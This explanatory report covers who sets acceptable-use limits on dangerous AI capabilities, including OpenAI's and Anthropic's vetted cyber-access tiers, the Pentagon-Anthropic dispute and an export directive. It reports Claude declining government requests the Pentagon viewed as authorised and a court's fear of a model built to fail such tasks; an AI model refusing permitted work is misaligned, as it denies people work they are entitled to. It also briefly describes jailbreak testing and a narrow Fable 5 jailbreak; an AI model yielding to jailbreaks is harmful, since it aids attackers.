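# Who sets acceptable-use limits on dangerous AI capabilities, and whom professional standards bind

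## What acceptable-use limits are, and how a standard comes to bind anyone

An acceptable-use limit is a rule on who may use an AI capability, for what purpose and under what conditions. Such limits matter most for dangerous capabilities, which could materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer networks or developing a biological weapon. AI companies currently write many of these limits themselves. People disagree about whether companies, expert bodies, private regulators or governments should set them. Whoever sets the limits will have to deal with developers who never agreed to follow anyone's rules.

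On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. It released the model two days later. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a web file.

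OpenAI therefore withheld some of the model's abilities from the public release. The public version reviews code for security and patches it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that this version refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw). A small group of testers got the fuller functions first.

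OpenAI drew that line itself. The Critical level comes from its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) described as an internal policy. OpenAI also ran the evaluation and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Its right to do so is mostly a supplier's ordinary right to choose what it sells and to whom, written into a contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a person enters an agreement with the company by using the service. In its *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, based on one author's ratings. According to Rost, the leading laboratories generally design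 their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria, with no democratic authorisation, though they have also put in place more safety measures than any law required.

### The forms a limit takes

Acceptable-use limits can be written policies, refusals and filters built into the system, or tiers of access. Astra's release used all of these.

A usage policy is a list of things the customer promises not to do. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* forbids weapons development and malicious cyber activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans the creation of malware but allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's permission to test. Such a policy works only if customers keep their promise or the company catches them breaking it. According to ConductAtlas's record of Anthropic's policy, penalties range from a warning to slower service to loss of the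 account.

Refusals and filters limit use without relying on a promise. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that scan for signs of misuse. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI expects the extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security.

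Under tiered access, some customers get fewer refusals than others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests of an earlier pair of models, the general model responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while a specialised model for approved defenders responded to 95%. Such programmes are called vetted access because users must first pass a check of their identity, purpose or affiliation.

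These forms can conflict. A researcher testing her own company's servers may stay well within Anthropic's written policy and still trigger its filters, which cannot easily verify who owns the servers. In practice, Anthropic resolves such conflicts by letting these users apply for adjusted access.

### What makes a capability dangerous

Whether a capability "materially helps" depends on what the person could have done without it. A model that recites a chemistry textbook adds little for someone who owns it. The worry is about help that makes up for a real lack of skill, time or money.

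In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples of dangerous models, such as one that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, or one with unprecedented offensive cyber abilities. They said it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall, and they did not think the models of 2023 had crossed it. By designating Astra, OpenAI claims that a model has now crossed a line of that kind in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's own definition.

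Nearly every capability on such a list has legitimate users, who often need the same output as an attacker. A defender may have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw matters. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber, a later model for security work, its officials said that the model had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which an attacker could also have used. According to press accounts summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the owners received reports of the flaws and patched them.

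Biology has the same difficulty. A vaccine researcher may ask which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies so that she can design a vaccine that still works after the virus changes. Someone trying to build a weapon could ask the same question. Anderljung and colleagues describe a case from chemistry in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic.

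The same white paper concludes that whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that the developer cannot see while building the model. Nearly every attempt to block bad uses therefore hinders good ones too. This is why so many limits depend on the user's identity and authorisation, and why someone has to decide whose claims about these to accept.

### Standards and the people who write them

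A standard is a written rule or method that many parties can follow in the same way. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or court obliges someone to follow it. Standards bodies, most of them private organisations, write and revise standards. For example, the European Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft standards for its AI legislation.

Professional bodies bring together the members of an occupation, such as physicians or engineers, and set professional standards, which are rules about how members must behave and what they must know. These standards apply to the engineer, while a technical standard applies to the bridge. In many occupations the two reinforce each other, since a competent engineer knows the technical standard for bridges and won't sign off on anything that falls short of it. Unlike a surgeon, an AI researcher can usually practise without belonging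 to a professional body.

Self-regulation means that the people who must follow the rules also write and enforce them. One company can do this alone, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework, or an industry can set up a self-regulatory organisation to make rules for its members, sometimes with a government agency supervising it. Delegation means that a government with the power to make a rule hands part of the work to someone else. European product-safety law has worked like this since the 1980s. Legislators set the goal, and technical standards supply the detail, such as what "sufficiently robust" means for a given product.

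An outsider is a developer or user who has not joined the body, signed the commitment or accepted the contract that would bind them to a standard. Outsiders are not necessarily reckless or hostile. They include small companies that have never heard of a commitment, as well as companies that read it and declined to sign.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

The term "safety standard" covers two kinds of document. A process standard sets out how to assess a risk, including which tests to run, who should check them and what to record. A limit sets how much risk, or which use, is allowed. In construction, a method for calculating how far a floor will sag under load is a process standard, and the maximum sag an inspector will pass is a limit. Engineers can agree on the calculation and still disagree about how much sag is acceptable.

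Anderljung and colleagues proposed a minimum set of safety standards for the most advanced models. Developers would thoroughly assess dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, follow a set protocol for deployment based on the assessed risk, and monitor for new information after release. These standards are nearly all procedural, and they set no common level of risk above which release is forbidden. A developer could therefore follow every step carefully and still release the model to everyone if it judged the remaining risk tolerable.

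A process standard could specify the jailbreak test behind the Astra figures and require an independent laboratory to repeat it. Even if that laboratory also got 91.5%, someone would still have to decide whether it is acceptable for 8.5% of disguised requests to get past the model's own refusals, given the other filters behind them, the model's value to defenders and the damage that one successful attack could do. OpenAI made that decision itself when it found its safeguards sufficient. Other AI laboratories may decide differently, and Rost cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that their safety policies vary substantially and share no common threshold for a dangerous capability.

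### Four routes by which a standard binds

A standard published by a standards body binds people only through membership, contract, statute or regulation, or liability after harm. The same standard can bind people in several of these ways at once.

Professions bind people to their standards through membership. An architect who joins an institute accepts its code of conduct, and the institute can discipline or expel her. The code's force depends on how much members would lose by leaving. It doesn't bind people who never joined, unless the law makes membership a condition of doing business, as American law does for most stockbrokers through an industry-run body called FINRA. The safety commitments that AI laboratories made to the White House in 2023, and later at a summit in Seoul, similarly cover only the companies that chose to take part.

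A contract can make a standard binding on the people who sign it. A bank can lend money for a house on condition that the builder follows a named fire-safety standard, even in a town with no building code. The contract binds people who care nothing for the standard and only want the loan, but it doesn't bind anyone who gets the same thing without signing. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access on application to the trained parameters of LLaMA, a language model. Anderljung and colleagues note that within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites in breach of the terms. Other people could then download them without applying to Meta.

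A statute or regulation binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. For example, a private association drafts a model building code, and a city council adopts it, often by citing the document instead of reprinting it (lawyers call this incorporation by reference). The code then binds every builder in the city, including those who don't belong to the association. It doesn't bind builders outside the city, and in practice it may have no effect on those whom no inspector visits. Government rules can vary widely in strictness. Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that fines developers after a breach and, more strictly, a licence that a developer must obtain before releasing a model or even before training one. The United States already has something close to a licence for dangerous biology. Most people who possess certain high-risk pathogens or toxins must register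 with the government, undergo security checks and admit inspectors.

Liability applies after an injury. If a balcony collapses and the injured tenant sues, the court asks whether the builder took reasonable care. A recognised standard, even a voluntary one, can serve as evidence of what a careful builder would have done. Liability can therefore apply to a builder who never joined a professional body or agreed to the standard, and who broke no building code. It doesn't cover harm that nobody can trace to the person who caused it, and it has little effect on a defendant who has no money or lives outside the court's jurisdiction. For harm on the scale of an epidemic, compensation would come too late for most of the people harmed.

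Membership and contract bind only people who consent to them. Statute and liability apply without consent, but only where a court or an agency has power over the person, and AI models cross borders easily. The hardest case for all four is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model, including by removing its refusals.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

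Company policies and release documents are the best source on which limits exist and whom they cover. They are weaker evidence that the limits hold, because the company reporting the test results usually ran the tests itself. Philosophical arguments can show whether choosing an acceptable level of risk is a technical question. Surveys can measure what level experts and the public would choose, though a survey majority has no authority to bind anyone.

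Statutes and court rulings provide narrower but more certain evidence of what the law requires a given party to do in a given place. Statistical studies and audits are the natural source of evidence on compliance, but companies that volunteer for a standard may already have been more careful before they joined. Histories of other fields, such as medicine or finance, show how a profession or a government dealt with people who stayed outside its standards, under conditions that AI may or may not share. Measurements of how capable non-signatories' models are, and how far they trail the leading models, indicate how much a limit on signatories can achieve, but these measurements go out of date within months.

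## Company-set limits in practice in 2026

During 2026, security researchers asked AI companies to relax some limits for them, and the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two others. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of a new model, apparently because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. The companies had set all of these limits themselves. How well the limits held depended largely on what the other side could do to the company.

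### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who is a defender

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access programme for security work, in February with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security initiative, uses the programme's admission rules.

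Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, as it stood in June, every customer got GPT-5.5, the general model of the time, with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with work such as analysing malware. OpenAI reserved a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Using that model required further approval, which a customer couldn't get just by signing a commercial contract.

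An applicant may have to describe her organisation, the work she wants to do and the account she will use. OpenAI then weighs her identity, the risk, the intended use and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor, which has little to do with her honesty, probably favours a well-known security company over an unknown tester.

An approved applicant may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to their own customers. OpenAI's application terms require organisations to cover the company's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

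Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, an initiative to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive security work. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon, recounted the launch in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access.

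Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level of access and covered other Claude models. In October it introduced three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the tier someone needs depends on the work they want to do.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Who reviews, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
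| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic; target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Anthropic; target of two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Anthropic with the US government; no set target |

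Anthropic prohibits some acts in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It states no exception for testers whose clients have requested such an attack. By default, it retains data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. A firm that tests clients' networks, rather than its own, needs separate approval for each service it offers.

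### What the companies borrow from the professions

Both companies took their central rule from professional security testing, where the system owner's permission distinguishes a test from a crime. Anthropic asks an in-house red team (employees who test their organisation's systems by attacking them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic also relies on credentials from other bodies for Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. It can also point to a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. An in-house team can offer individual certificates such as the OSCP, along with evidence of its employer's security programme, such as ISO/IEC 27001 certification.

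These credentials remain voluntary for anyone who doesn't want Anthropic's less restricted models. A tester who does want them may now find it worth getting a certificate that she never needed for her clients. This is the contract route to binding force, with model access as the inducement. However, an OSCP certificate shows that its holder can break into computers, and a skilled criminal could earn one too. Anthropic therefore asks for other assurances, many of which depend on an employer. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks, use company accounts and control the devices their staff work on.

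Neither cyber programme includes a biosafety review, in which a university committee typically examines an experiment with dangerous organisms before it begins. Anthropic's cyber verification leaves its biology safeguards unchanged in every tier, so passing it wouldn't help a vaccine researcher.

### A researcher without an employer

An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of her work. She may also have to take a live selfie. If Anthropic approves her, she can take part in bug bounty schemes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. She can't get Red Team Access, even if she holds the same certificate as a tester at a large firm.

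She could get around this by starting a firm. A small firm that lacks an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It must also publish information about its services and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm with a recent CVE credit in its own name doesn't need the second tester, so a one-person company might meet these criteria if it can also attest to the required security controls. Anthropic warns that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval.

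OpenAI also accepts applications from individuals, though one researcher's experience suggests that the result can be arbitrary. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described applying for access for personal research. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system rejected the application, and support staff said they could not escalate it. Anthropic had admitted the same person to its programme immediately. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a smoother case, in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher that afternoon.

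These are two anecdotes, and neither company says on its programme page how many applicants it rejects, so outsiders can't tell from these sources how often honest researchers are turned away or dishonest ones are approved. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

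### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

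Lin found that these two exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

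Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with Anthropic, which would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting Anthropic off within days.

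### Who should have decided

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions gains some control over military operations without answering to voters. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and elected leaders answer for how they act within it. The argument is also practical, because a commander has good reason not to depend on a call to a supplier in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected in particular to a proposal that he said the company had made in December 2025, which would have required officials to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to an exclusion.

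Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. According to Lin, he based his case for the exclusions on what Anthropic had learned from training and testing Claude. He thought the model was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

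Anthropic's expertise gives it better grounds for excluding autonomous weapons than for excluding surveillance. A developer knows a great deal about how often its model makes mistakes, and a better model could change whether autonomous weapons should be excluded. Whether American law permits too much surveillance is mainly a political question, and training a model gives a company no special authority on it. Anthropic's stronger claim on surveillance is the ordinary right of a supplier to decline to sell for a purpose it objects to. The Pentagon can respond by buying elsewhere. It had that option, since Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

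### Two statutes and two rulings

The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a risk and make others stop using Claude. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes with different routes to judicial review.

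The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and granted it summary judgment on most of its claims on 27 August. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government had backed away from its claim of a hidden backdoor. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process.

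The government's conduct weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic an unacceptable risk, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

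The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers "any person" who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology that the government buys, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard this case and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict and sided with the Pentagon.

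On 25 September the same court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design the model to fail at tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motive didn't matter under this statute. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms.

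The rulings differ partly because Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with what the company might build into one beforehand. PJ Media reported that the appellate record describes Claude declining government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. But Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it for use, and such tests ought to reveal many unwanted refusals.

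Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic said the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic argued that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now presumptively reaches every government contractor. That may overstate the ruling, but the majority's reasoning seems to extend to any company that trains refusals into a model and sells it to the Pentagon.

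The dispute was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and it left Lin's judgment in place.

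### Whether government contracts now require "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum instructing Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The instruction doesn't apply to civilian agencies.

Anthropic's California suit didn't challenge this memorandum. Lin ruled on Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the formal designation. Even a complete victory in both courts would therefore remove the label without restoring Anthropic's two exclusions to any Pentagon contract. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms would need an exception to the memorandum or a new policy.

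### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to restrict Claude less. In June another part of the government acted as if Anthropic had restricted it too little.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

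The government used its power over exports. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, and American rules can also treat releasing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic wrote that the government had cited "national security authorities", but Anthropic's statement does not name a statute.

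The reason for the order is less certain than the type of authority behind it, because the public account comes mainly from the company that received the order. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, an entry in a database of regulation, relies on Anthropic's announcement and marks that source as non-official. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

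Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company said that government agencies, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrower jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

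That argument is persuasive if the demonstration was the government's only evidence. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and officials may have known more than they put in the letter. They could also reasonably have worried that a method that exposed minor flaws in one program would expose serious ones in another.

Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 through its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users.

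While it complied, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. This is consistent with its position against the Pentagon, because in both disputes Anthropic accepted that the state may set stricter limits than its own but claimed the right to withhold uses the state would allow. The Pentagon rejected only Anthropic's claim to that right.

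### Who prevailed, and by what lever

A researcher whom OpenAI turns away can apply again, go to Anthropic or use the public model instead. She has no other way to press the company, so its decision is usually final. The US government now helps Anthropic review applications to its Specialized Access programme. It began doing so within months of the President's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products.

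The Pentagon's power as a customer wasn't enough to change Anthropic's terms. Its power to make other companies stop using Claude was a larger threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic still kept both exclusions, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon could obtain AI from suppliers that didn't object. The export directive worked far more quickly, taking both models offline without a court hearing. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons for the directive.

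These outcomes don't show whether the limits were good ones. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it can't say whether either exclusion prevented anything. Nobody has shown publicly that taking Fable 5 offline for 19 days stopped an attack, or how many defenders it delayed. Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose a target. The D.C. Circuit majority left Hegseth to weigh the technology's risks, and Lin ruled on retaliation, procedure and statutory wording.

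## Whether acceptable risk is a question for experts

A developer may know better than anyone how often its model makes mistakes, but that gives it little authority to say how many mistakes other people should tolerate. Anyone who wants an expert body to set limits on dangerous capabilities has to explain why experts should decide how much risk is acceptable as well as estimate how much there is.

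### Why leave it to experts

Legislators can't judge an AI model without help. To decide whether Astra was safe enough to release, someone had to understand what it could do to a hardened browser, how its filters worked together and what an attacker could do with a partial answer. AI companies have much of this knowledge, but in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse a model and where society is vulnerable. A competent expert body would need both kinds of knowledge, so a company's own safety team wouldn't be enough.

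Experts can also change a rule quickly. Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted cyber access with three tiers without waiting for a legislature. A law that named a particular jailbreak test might be out of date before it took effect. Speed is a good reason to let experts write and revise the tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose the level of risk, since the amount of danger people will accept probably doesn't change every few months.

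Finally, experts don't have to win elections, whereas a minister might approve a popular model just before a vote or ban a useful one after a frightening news story. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg feared that political pressure would force a bad decision about the emergency cooling system in American reactors before scientists had finished their work. Small experiments in Idaho had raised doubts about the system, and people were announcing the outcome at licensing hearings while specialists were still arguing about what the results meant.

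But Weinberg also gave an example that points the other way. Soviet engineers faced almost no public debate, and until shortly before he wrote, they built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells because they considered the accident a shell is meant to contain too unlikely to plan for. American engineers, who had to answer to a noisy public, added one safety system after another. Weinberg thought this extra caution was an advantage and credited it partly to public participation. The two countries differed in many other ways, including a powerful American advisory committee on reactor safety, so the comparison only suggests that protecting experts from public panic can also keep useful questions from reaching them.

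### Questions that science can't answer

Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that look like ordinary questions of fact but that science can't answer. One of his examples was the effect of a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standards bodies then accepted for the public. Experiments at high doses suggested that this dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, if the effect was proportional to the dose. To test that directly at the 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 8 billion mice.

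Very rare accidents raise the same problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. Their estimates were around 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the list of failures was complete, or check the answer by running a thousand reactors for 10,000 years.

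The risk of AI misuse is harder to estimate than the risk of a reactor accident. Reactor engineers at least have test data on valves and control rods. The chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic depends largely on what a few people decide to do, and Weinberg thought the social sciences would always be poor at predicting what individuals do.

In a letter to the journal *Minerva* that was also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. If estimates of AI risk are poor only because the field is young, governments could rely on them more as they improve. But people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Weinberg treated choices about value as a separate problem, and he thought politics had to settle them where people disagreed.

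He gave scientists the more modest job of saying where the science ends, and admitted they often do it badly. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would concede that the available science couldn't resolve the question.

### Two experts who agree on the odds

Suppose Ana and Ben assess a model that is unusually good at virology. They agree that releasing it to everyone would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 1,000 people. Ana would release it and Ben wouldn't.

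Part of their dispute may be factual. Ana may expect the model to speed up vaccine research, while Ben doubts it. They may disagree about whether a competitor is about to release something similar, in which case holding back would prevent little, or about whether vetted access would preserve most of the benefit. Evidence could in principle narrow all of these disagreements.

Now suppose Ana and Ben agree on all the facts. General release would save five lives a year through better medicine, but it would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 1,000 people, an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Vetted access would save four lives a year and add almost no risk. Ana chooses general release because it would save a net 4.9 lives a year on average. Ben still chooses vetted access because the thousand victims would die in a single disaster, most of them would never have used the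 model, and nobody would have asked them. He would accept saving almost one fewer life a year to avoid imposing that risk on them.

Ben and Ana have the same facts but disagree about whether average deaths are all that matters. No further experiment would show that Ben is wrong about this, and virologists have no special training in the question.

Regulators also disagree about acceptable risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, many of them limit each person's risk of death from a hazard to about 1 in a million per year. If the epidemic could strike anyone in the world, it would add a risk of roughly 1 in 80 billion for the average person, far below that limit. But regulators often have a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, British authorities treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances.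 A Swiss office set its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. The risk from Ana and Ben's model would equal the British limit and be 100,000 times the Swiss one.

Those limits were not written for AI. The gap between them is much too large for calculation alone to explain, even allowing for the differences between a tunnel and a lorry full of chemicals. Whoever set them also had to decide how much worse it is for people to die together than separately, and how much safety was worth paying for.

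The number of models also matters. If ten companies each release a model with this risk, and the risks are independent, the combined chance of at least one such epidemic is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 5% over 50 years. An expert who approves one model at a time may never have to consider the combined risk. If society limits the combined risk instead, someone must decide which companies may use the permitted amount.

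### Three ways to choose a level

In 1980, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed methods for deciding whether a risk is acceptable in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They developed it into a book, *Acceptable Risk*, the following year. They compared professional judgement, formal analysis, and the use of risks that people already accept as a benchmark. They also argued that people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and dangers, rather than accepting risks in isolation. Ben might have accepted the 1 in 10,000 chance if vetted access hadn't been available.

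Professional judgement means relying on what trained practitioners consider safe enough. Weinberg described how an engineer who is unsure of a new alloy makes the part thicker than it probably needs to be. This works well in a field with a long record of failures to learn from, but AI developers have a much shorter one. Weinberg also noted that the budget largely determines how much the engineer overdesigns, and in an AI company, the employer sets the budget.

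The second method starts with dangers people already live with. Some regulators have looked at the risks of driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why the figure of 1 in a million is so common. But people may tolerate a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A driver also benefits from driving and has some control over the risk, unlike a bystander in an epidemic.

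Formal analysis adds up the costs and benefits. Maritime regulators did this by working out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airline revenue to measure the benefit, and applying the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture the value of a scientific discovery. An analyst must also decide how much a life is worth and how much weight to give future generations. An advantage of formal analysis is that the analyst must write these choices down, so other people can object to them.

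Experts are useful in all three methods, but each method also requires a value judgement, such as setting the safety budget, choosing the comparison or putting a price on a life.

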